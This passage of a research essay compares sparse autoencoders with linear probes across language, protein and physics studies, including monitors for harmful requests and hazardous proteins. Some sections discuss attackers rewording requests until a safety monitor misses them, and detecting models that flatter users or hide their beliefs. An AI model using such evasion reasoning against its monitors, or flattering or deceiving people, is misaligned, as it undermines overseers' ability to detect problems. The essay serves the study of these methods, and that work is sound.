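The researchers compared four methods on three datasets: pairs of headlines that Upworthy had shown to readers at random, Yelp restaurant reviews, and speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07. BERTopic groups embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's units. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset.

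| Method | Significant hypotheses, of 60 | Headlines, AUROC | Yelp, share of variation explained | Congress, AUROC | Cost on Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 24 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 23 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.68 | $11.02 |

To limit costs, NLParam and HypoGeniC used at most 20,000 training examples, far fewer than HypotheSAEs had for Yelp and Congress. This difference can't explain the result on headlines, where every method had the full training set. HypotheSAEs produced 15 significant hypotheses on headlines and its closest rival produced five, though this count favours methods that produce fewer redundant hypotheses. HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings best, but partly by using hypotheses that nearly restate the rating, such as disappointment with the dining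 experience. HypoGeniC was also limited to GPT-4o-mini for proposing hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o.

BERTopic came much closer to HypotheSAEs when the right answers were topics. In a test on congressional bills with five known topics to recover, BERTopic's average F1 was 0.65, and HypotheSAEs' was 0.67.

Comparing HypotheSAEs with these rival methods doesn't isolate what the SAE adds, because the methods differ in other ways too. Peng and colleagues report that the hypotheses were worse when they skipped the SAE and selected entries of the embedding directly. This comparison comes closest to isolating the SAE's contribution, but single entries are a weak baseline here, as they probably were in ESM-2.

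Some of the hypotheses were new. An earlier study had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other, and counts of those phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74. Not all of the hypotheses concern political views. The strongest sign of a Republican speaker in the main run was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so this probably reflects who was managing the debate. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to account for variables the researcher specifies, which might filter out such cases. In economics, *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes generating many hypotheses with SAEs and testing them together.

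### Why labels favour the linear probe

Movva and colleagues also measured how well they could predict the outcome at each stage of their method. On headlines, a classifier using all the SAE's latents had an AUROC 0.08 lower than one using the original embeddings. So the SAE that did best at suggesting what drives clicks would have predicted clicks less well than a linear probe. This is some of the best evidence for the task explanation, because the data and the SAE are the same for both tasks. But on Yelp and Congress, the full set of latents predicted the outcome about as well as the embeddings.

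Peng and colleagues attribute such losses to the information that an SAE discards, but a probe's performance also depends on whether the information is in a form that a simple classifier can use. In AxBench, linear probes on activations outperformed word counts, even though an activation can't contain more information than the text it came from.

A linear probe can learn any direction in the activation space from labels, while an SAE probe has to build its direction from latents that were fixed before anyone named the concept. Suppose a concept's direction is an equal mix of 100 latent directions at right angles to one another. An SAE probe limited to 16 of these latents can reach a cosine similarity of at most √(16/100) = 0.4 with the concept's direction. Given enough labels, a linear probe can match it exactly.

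### When should a few latents win?

With few labels, the linear probe's freedom becomes a weakness. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a rough rule for how many measurements it takes to find k relevant items among d: a multiple of k × ln(d/k). Each labelled example acts somewhat like a measurement of the unknown weights. For 16 latents out of 16,384, the rule gives

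16 × ln(16,384 / 16) = 16 × ln(1,024) ≈ 111

A counting argument gives a similar figure. There are about 10⁵⁴ ways to choose 16 latents from 16,384, and each yes-or-no label can at best halve the remaining possibilities on average, so finding the exact set takes about 180 labels. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights. If those weights are unrestricted, the probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly until it has more examples than weights, so it may need thousands of labels.

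That apparent advantage requires the concept to be sparse in the latents and the linear probe to be unregularised, meaning that nothing discourages large or complicated weights. If the concept takes 128 latents instead of 16, the rule gives about 620 examples, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes did better with more latents. Few researchers would use an unregularised probe with 100 examples. Penalising large weights or using only the main principal components greatly reduces how much the labels have to determine. One of the five baselines in the 113-task study used principal components, which may be why SAE probes had no meaningful advantage there when labels were scarce.

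The calculation also doesn't explain why SAE probes did better with few labels in Tsui and colleagues' protein study. Those probes used every latent, and their lead didn't shrink as the number of labels grew. Even the top 5% of their latents accounted for well under half of the variance. By the same rule, finding those 205 latents among 4,096 would take over 600 labels, more than any of the experiments used.

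A more likely reason is that Tsui's team trained each SAE on relatives of the protein it was studying. The latents could then specialise in the kinds of variation that mattered for the task, whereas the Gemma Scope SAEs have to cover text of every kind. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data also helped the DeepMind team's probes, which fits this explanation. The protein study's comparison was less demanding too, with two baselines instead of five. Its gain was small, so there may not be much of a gap to explain.

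### New combinations of known concepts

An SAE might do worse than other methods at detecting concepts because sparse codes are unsuited to the task or because current SAEs find poor codes. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tried to separate these explanations using artificial data with known concepts. Some pairs of concepts appeared together only in the test data. For example, the training data paired concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. A probe for concept 1 can do well in training by relying partly on concept 2, and then fail on the new pair.

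Ordinary SAEs compute a code in a single step. The researchers compared them with FISTA, which searches for the best sparse code separately for each input. When they gave FISTA the true dictionary, it classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, even with 10,000 concepts, so a good sparse code could solve the task despite superposition. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over a linear probe.

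The SAE's quick encoder was only a small part of the problem here, unlike in the two-dimensional example at the start, where a slower search recovered the lost concept. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAE's dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA, a slower search, the results hardly improved. Many of the dictionary's directions were wrong, and a better search can't correct them.

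A new dictionary learned using FISTA throughout worked well with up to 500 concepts, reaching 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With thousands of concepts, it was less accurate than the linear probe because it too failed to find the right directions.

On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, this method beat a TopK SAE on all eight text-classification datasets, with an average accuracy of 95.8% against 94.6% for the SAE and 95.6% for the linear probe. These tests didn't include new combinations of concepts, so they can't confirm the main finding on a real model. But they suggest that some of the SAE's deficit at detection comes from how researchers train it, so different training could reduce it. Wrong directions should also harm discovery, since a latent that mixes two concepts will suggest a misleading hypothesis.

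### Other ways to make discoveries

There are cheaper ways to make discoveries than using SAEs. BERTopic costs less than the standard version of HypotheSAEs, and asking a language model requires no SAE. Two studies co-written by Nanda compared how well SAEs and language models describe differences between sets of texts, and they reached different conclusions.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of its SAE's latents fired on each one. Llama only processed the texts, so they could come from any model. Comparing how often latents fired showed, for instance, that Grok 4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models did. Hypotheses generated with the SAE described larger differences on average than those from a language model that compared the texts directly, and the direct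 method cost two to eight times as much. This cost comparison excludes training the SAE, which the company Goodfire had already released.

The SAE was also better at finding unexpected correlations. The researchers hid ten unusual texts, such as Croatian passages full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the planted patterns, but a language model found them only when the texts were in certain orders. In the training data for the model Tülu 3, the SAE method linked certain maths prompts to answers containing "I hope it is correct", a pattern the language-model baseline missed. Tülu 3 had learned this pattern and also used the phrase in answers to some coding questions.

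Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the language-model method. The new version lists the differences between two models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts, groups similar differences and summarises each group. It did about as well as an SAE method at producing hypotheses that held on new prompts, and its descriptions of behaviour were more useful. When a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the language-model method reported tables, while the SAE method reported pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language-model method detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave answers about one-seventh as long as before.

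The two studies also scored hypotheses differently. Jiang's team measured how much more often a behaviour appeared in one set of texts. Kempf and colleagues object that this mixes two things: f, the share of comparisons in which the behaviour appears, and a, how often the hypothesis then names the right model. The combined score is roughly

f × (2a − 1)

A behaviour scores 0.10 if it appears in 10% of comparisons and always points to the right model, or if it appears in every comparison but points to the right model only 55% of the time. Kempf's team reported frequency and accuracy separately. Since the methods changed as well as the scoring, it's hard to say which change removed the SAE's lead.

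Neither of Kempf's methods detected that one model had learned to assume its user was female, because the assumption rarely showed in its answers. An SAE attached to the model itself might have detected it, but both methods analyzed only text.

The simple baselines that Kantamneni and colleagues used to check data were also competitive with SAEs, as was semantic search in the auditing game. SAEs seem most useful for discovery when the dataset is large and the pattern is rare or oddly specific, because a language model can't process thousands of texts at once and may not check for such a pattern.

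### Known concepts without labels

One of Jiang's experiments is hard to place on either side of the distinction. It tested retrieval of texts with a named property, such as a model stuck in a repetitive loop. The user supplies the concept, so this is a known-concept task, yet the SAE matched or beat standard embedding searches on most datasets. For the repetitive-loop query, an embedding search returned a text about such loops, while the SAE returned a text that contained one.

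The user here had only a description, with no labelled examples, so the availability of labels may matter more than whether the concept is known. A linear probe needs labels to find a direction, which makes a ready-made latent more valuable when there are none. But AxBench is evidence against a simple version of this rule, because latents chosen by description were much worse at detection there than asking a language model, which also needs no labelled examples. The SAE's advantage in retrieval may be mainly over embeddings, when there are so many texts that having a language model read them all would be expensive.

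### Acting on a discovery

Safety researchers often need to detect a problem reliably after they have discovered it. If a developer uses an SAE to discover that a model flatters its users, they will want to catch flattery in millions of conversations. The obvious next step is to collect labelled examples of flattery and train a linear probe on them, so that the developer doesn't have to rely on the SAE for detection, where it is weak.

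It works only if someone can label the examples. A language model can judge whether a reply is flattering, but it may not be able to tell from the text whether another model is hiding what it believes. Marks had this situation in mind, where no dataset isolates the behaviour. OpenAI's toxic persona latent became more active in some fine-tuned models that still gave no misaligned answers on the main test, so labelling those answers would have produced no positive examples. In such cases the latent may have to serve as the detector, and the cases it misses matter again.

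Biologists can also label a new concept, but often only by running experiments. Checking a HypotheSAEs suggestion against thousands of headlines costs cents, whereas each proposed binding site may need a separate laboratory test. The argument that false leads are cheap to discard is therefore weaker for proteins than for text.

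## Does the scientific domain itself make a difference?

Domain seems to explain little of the difference in how useful SAEs are when the task stays the same. A probe that can use all of an SAE's latents usually performs about as well as a linear probe in biology and physics, and often in language too. The advantages of scientific subjects mostly make an imperfect latent easier to check and less risky to rely on.

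### Why proteins might suit SAEs

Proteins are built from only 20 kinds of amino acid, and evolution has reused the same motifs in thousands of proteins. A motif that recurs in nearly the same form but is missing from most proteins resembles the rare, distinct concepts that sparsity training favours. Biologists can also check latents against databases, whereas AI safety researchers have no comparable catalogue of human intentions.

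A good database doesn't guarantee success, though, as Kendiukhov's result on gene regulation showed.

Harmful intent also depends on who does the labelling. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people label 1,275 prompts that an automatic classifier had found difficult. Where more than one person labelled a prompt, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. Kappa adjusts the observed agreement, pₒ, for the agreement that chance would produce, pₑ:

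κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If two people each called half the prompts harmful, chance agreement (pₑ) would be 0.5, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean they agreed on about 78% of prompts. The new labels matched those in the original dataset for only 72% of prompts. Agreement on ordinary prompts is probably higher. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that language models acting as annotators split almost evenly on a question about the cost of bribing a referee at a school soccer match.

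But vague labels can't explain much of the DeepMind result, because they should have made the linear probe less accurate too, and Smith and colleagues found that the probe was nearly perfect.

### Adversaries and the cost of a miss

A biologist who follows a false lead loses time and money, but proteins don't change to avoid detection. A monitor for harmful requests faces people who can reword a request until it gets through. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of harmful requests and each rewording is an independent attempt. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is

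1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it averages over the test prompts, while an attacker looks for the ones that the monitor misses.

These differences raise the standard that any detector has to meet, whether it is a linear probe or an SAE probe. That helps explain why safety researchers are harder to satisfy than biologists, but not why an SAE probe would lose to a linear probe on the same prompts. Safety tasks in scientific models and scientific subjects in language models are more useful for explaining that.

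### Hazardous proteins in protein models

*VFUSE* (Yu and Olson, 2026) tested whether probes could detect hazardous proteins from the activations of RFdiffusion3, which designs proteins, and RoseTTAFold3, which predicts how they fold. The paper repeats the results of a 48-hour hackathon project on 275 proteins and adds a second dataset of 1,200. "Hazardous" is a human category, much like "harmful". It groups proteins by what they do to people, though they have little else in common.

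The researchers trained SAEs with 12,288 latents on several layers. They averaged the latents over each protein and fitted a logistic regression on all of them, then did the same with the raw activations. They never split a family of similar sequences between training and test data. The table gives the average AUROC over five test groups, with the standard deviation.

| Model and layer | Proteins | Linear probe | SAE probe |
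|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion3, layer 6 | 275 | 0.592 ± 0.027 | 0.599 ± 0.106 |
| RFdiffusion3, layer 8 | 275 | 0.718 ± 0.108 | 0.699 ± 0.136 |
| RFdiffusion3, layer 12 | 275 | 0.763 ± 0.136 | 0.817 ± 0.102 |
| RoseTTAFold3, layer 12 | 275 | 0.738 ± 0.095 | 0.706 ± 0.076 |
| RoseTTAFold3, layer 16 | 275 | 0.776 ± 0.098 | 0.758 ± 0.127 |
| RoseTTAFold3, layer 12 | 1,200 | 0.807 ± 0.069 | 0.848 ± 0.062 |
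| RoseTTAFold3, layer 16 | 1,200 | 0.803 ± 0.061 | 0.820 ± 0.060 |

On the hackathon data, the SAE probe lost in three layers, roughly tied in one and won clearly only in layer 12 of RFdiffusion3. Even that win is uncertain. The SAE probe's scores there ranged from 0.717 to 0.982 across the five test groups. If the two probes' scores varied independently, the standard error of the 0.054 difference would be

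√[(0.102² + 0.136²) / 5] ≈ 0.076

The true uncertainty may be smaller, because both probes were presumably tested on the same groups and would do worse on the same ones. Readers can't check this, because the paper gives the scores for each group only for the SAE probe. The paper also calls some of the SAE's gains significant but reports no test of the differences.

The SAE probe does better in both layers on the larger dataset, again by less than one standard deviation. In layer 12 of RoseTTAFold3, it trailed by 0.032 on the small dataset and led by 0.041 on the large one. The domain and the kind of task were the same both times, so neither can explain the reversal. Over all seven rows, the SAE probe's average lead is less than 0.01. A commenter on the post that announced *VFUSE* called the results mixed, which seems right.

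This is still a better result for SAEs than the one on harmful intent. The linear probes scored at most 0.81, which left room for an SAE probe to score higher, and the SAE probe did about as well as they did on protein families that weren't in its training data. A specialised classifier that uses only the protein's sequence has scored 0.92, though on a different benchmark.

The best single latent had an AUROC of 0.819 on the small dataset, far above the roughly 0.64 that the best of 12,288 uninformative latents would reach by chance on 275 unrelated proteins. But Yu and Olson scored single latents without keeping protein families apart, so the latent may partly track families. They also tried steering with a difference in means instead of an SAE latent. It had no measurable effect, which is weak evidence about SAEs because no SAE latent was used.

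### Biological misuse in a language model

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues studied the reverse case, a biological subject in a language model. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, they trained classifiers to detect prompts intended to misuse biology. They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and described their findings as preliminary.

When the classifiers used each SAE latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, they did slightly better than raw activations on synthetic prompts and slightly worse on prompts written by people. Their clearest advantage was on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, where they had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The Gemma latent for "living room", by contrast, failed in French, though a classifier with many latents doesn't depend on any one of them.

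Bricken's team already considered raw activations a strong baseline, and attention pooling later made that baseline stronger on other datasets. Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the comparison on the original prompts, so it is unclear whether the slight advantage of sparse autoencoder features would hold there against the stronger baseline.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier only on the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the latents fail to capture. It did about as well as the classifiers trained on latents or raw activations. The researchers suspected that the sparsity penalty, which makes latent activations too small, leaves a trace of every concept in the error. This result makes any probe score harder to interpret, because a probe can evidently succeed on a representation that nobody designed to isolate the concept.

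### A neutrino model with exact labels

Physics allows a test with precise labels and no adversaries. IceCube is a neutrino detector made of light sensors buried in Antarctic ice, and PolarBERT is a model trained on its data to estimate each neutrino's direction. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the 256 numbers PolarBERT uses to summarise an event. The SAE has 1,024 latents, about 16 of which are active at a time. The events were simulated, so the researchers knew the true directions, and they defined most of their concepts with formulas applied to the sensor readings.

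Their standard was stricter than in most biological studies. A latent had to separate two classes of event with an AUROC of at least 0.75, and keep separating them when the researchers compared only events with similar brightness, pulse counts and directions. They then tested it on new events and looked for equivalents in three more SAEs trained from different random starts.

Most latents matched none of the concepts tested. The best latent in the final layer distinguished bright, clean events from dim, noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.911, which fell to 0.79 after the strictest matching. An SAE for the second layer had a latent for depth in the ice with an AUROC of 0.986.

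The researchers also tried to predict PolarBERT's mistakes. A linear probe separated the quarter of events with the largest errors in direction from the quarter with the smallest, with an AUROC of 0.925. No single latent passed the test for this concept. The labels were exact, so vague labeling can't explain why the latents failed.

However, this compares one latent with a probe that can combine all 256 numbers. For several other properties, the researchers also tested probes that could use every latent. The table gives the share of the variation each method explained in the final layer.

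| Property of the event | Best single latent | All latents | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| How closely the light follows a line | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Vertical spread | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Concentration of charge in a few sensors | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

With all the latents, the SAE probe tied on three properties and lost on one. To reach 90% of its all-latent score, it needed 32 latents for duration and 128 or 256 for the other three properties. These counts are upper limits because the selection method doesn't always find the smallest set.

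The table suggests that comparisons between fields depend heavily on how many latents are allowed. Under the harmful-intent test's limit of 50 latents, SAEs would probably have looked poor on most of these physical properties too.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also compared the SAE latents with the principal components of the activations, a baseline that many protein studies lack. On clean events, one component scored 0.846 and the best latent 0.911. On noisy events, the same component scored 0.847 and the best latent 0.840. The SAE therefore had a modest advantage over another method that needs no labels on clean events, and none on noisy events.

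The latents stood out more in experiments that tested what the model uses. Setting the bright-and-clean latent to zero changed PolarBERT's average error in direction by only 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated latents did. The team then trained a second network on the same activations to predict the size of PolarBERT's error. Removing the latent raised that network's predictions by roughly a third. PolarBERT therefore represents how clean an event is without using it to estimate direction, but another network can use the same information. The researchers had defined clean events before they looked for this latent, so a direction found by a linear probe might have worked as well. Some latents varied with the neutrino's direction in ways nobody had specified, but none of those passed the tests.

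### SAEs trained on one field of text

Protein SAEs also cover a narrower subject than the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have to cover text of every kind. If this explains the gap, SAEs trained on a single subject should do better on that subject than SAEs trained on general text.

SAEs trained on text from a single domain reconstruct activations on that text better than general-purpose SAEs do. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. On medical text, these explained about 15–20% more of the variation in activations than Gemma Scope SAEs did. Their latents also tended to be more clinical. One tracked infectious mononucleosis, while some Gemma Scope latents active on the same material tracked words such as "often". Some of the gain may come from the format, since nearly all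 the training text was exam questions in the same layout.

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, kept a general SAE and trained a small second one on whatever the first failed to reconstruct. The sum of the two outputs replaces the original reconstruction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, adding 1,024 latents had these effects:

| Text | Variation explained before | After |
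|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |

Reconstruction of general text barely changed. The largest gain was on Russian, which isn't a scientific subject, so the benefit comes from training on the right kind of data, whether or not it is scientific. Fine-tuning the whole SAE on the debates raised the score on them to 0.850 but lowered the score on general text from 0.719 to 0.515.

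Neither study compares its SAEs with linear probes on a detection task, and better reconstruction doesn't reliably improve detection. The best evidence on whether it does comes from Google DeepMind, whose fine-tuning on chat data narrowed the gap to the linear probe without closing it. Bricken's team also trained SAEs with extra biological text, which improved their classifiers on every test set except the one written by people. Specialised training therefore probably accounts for some of the difference in results between proteins and text, but no one has shown that it lets SAEs outperform linear probes on a language task.

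### Comparing the domains on the same task

A fair comparison would use the same task and the same limit on the number of latents in both domains. No study does this, but several studies report probes that could use all the latents. The DeepMind probes on reconstructions count as such probes, because any linear probe on a reconstruction is also a linear probe on the latents that produced it.

| Domain | Detection or prediction task | SAE probe minus linear probe |
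|---|---|---|
| Language | Harmful intent, familiar prompts | About −0.002 |
| Language | Harmful intent, unfamiliar prompts | −0.04 to −0.05 |
| Language | Which headline gets more clicks | −0.08 |
| Language | Biological misuse | Slightly below zero to +0.06 |
| Proteins | Hazardous proteins | −0.03 to +0.05 |
| Proteins | Melting temperature of nanobodies | +0.01 to +0.04 |
| Proteins | Function with 8 to 384 labels | About +0.02 on average |
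| Physics | Four properties of neutrino events | −0.09 to +0.01 |

The rows use different measures, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Proteins score slightly higher than language, but the differences are mostly within the noise, and the protein SAEs received specialised training. Physics, which has the most exact labels, looks no better than language. The domain itself perhaps makes a difference of a few hundredths, but other differences between the studies could explain that too.

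Single latents don't show a clear pattern by domain either. In *LAMBDA*, Evo 2's prophage latent did nearly as well as a trained classifier. On ordinary text, latents chosen with labels in AxBench also did nearly as well as a linear probe, though AxBench's choice of concepts probably helped. Single latents in the neutrino model were far behind.

Researchers could separate these influences with fairly small experiments, such as restricting the protein probes to 20 latents or giving a harmful-intent probe every latent of an SAE trained only on chat.

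Domain matters more when someone has to check what a latent means. The neutrino researchers added artificial noise to their events and saw the noise latent rise and the bright-and-clean latent fall, as expected from the latents' labels. A safety researcher can similarly reword a prompt, but someone must then judge whether the user's intent has changed.
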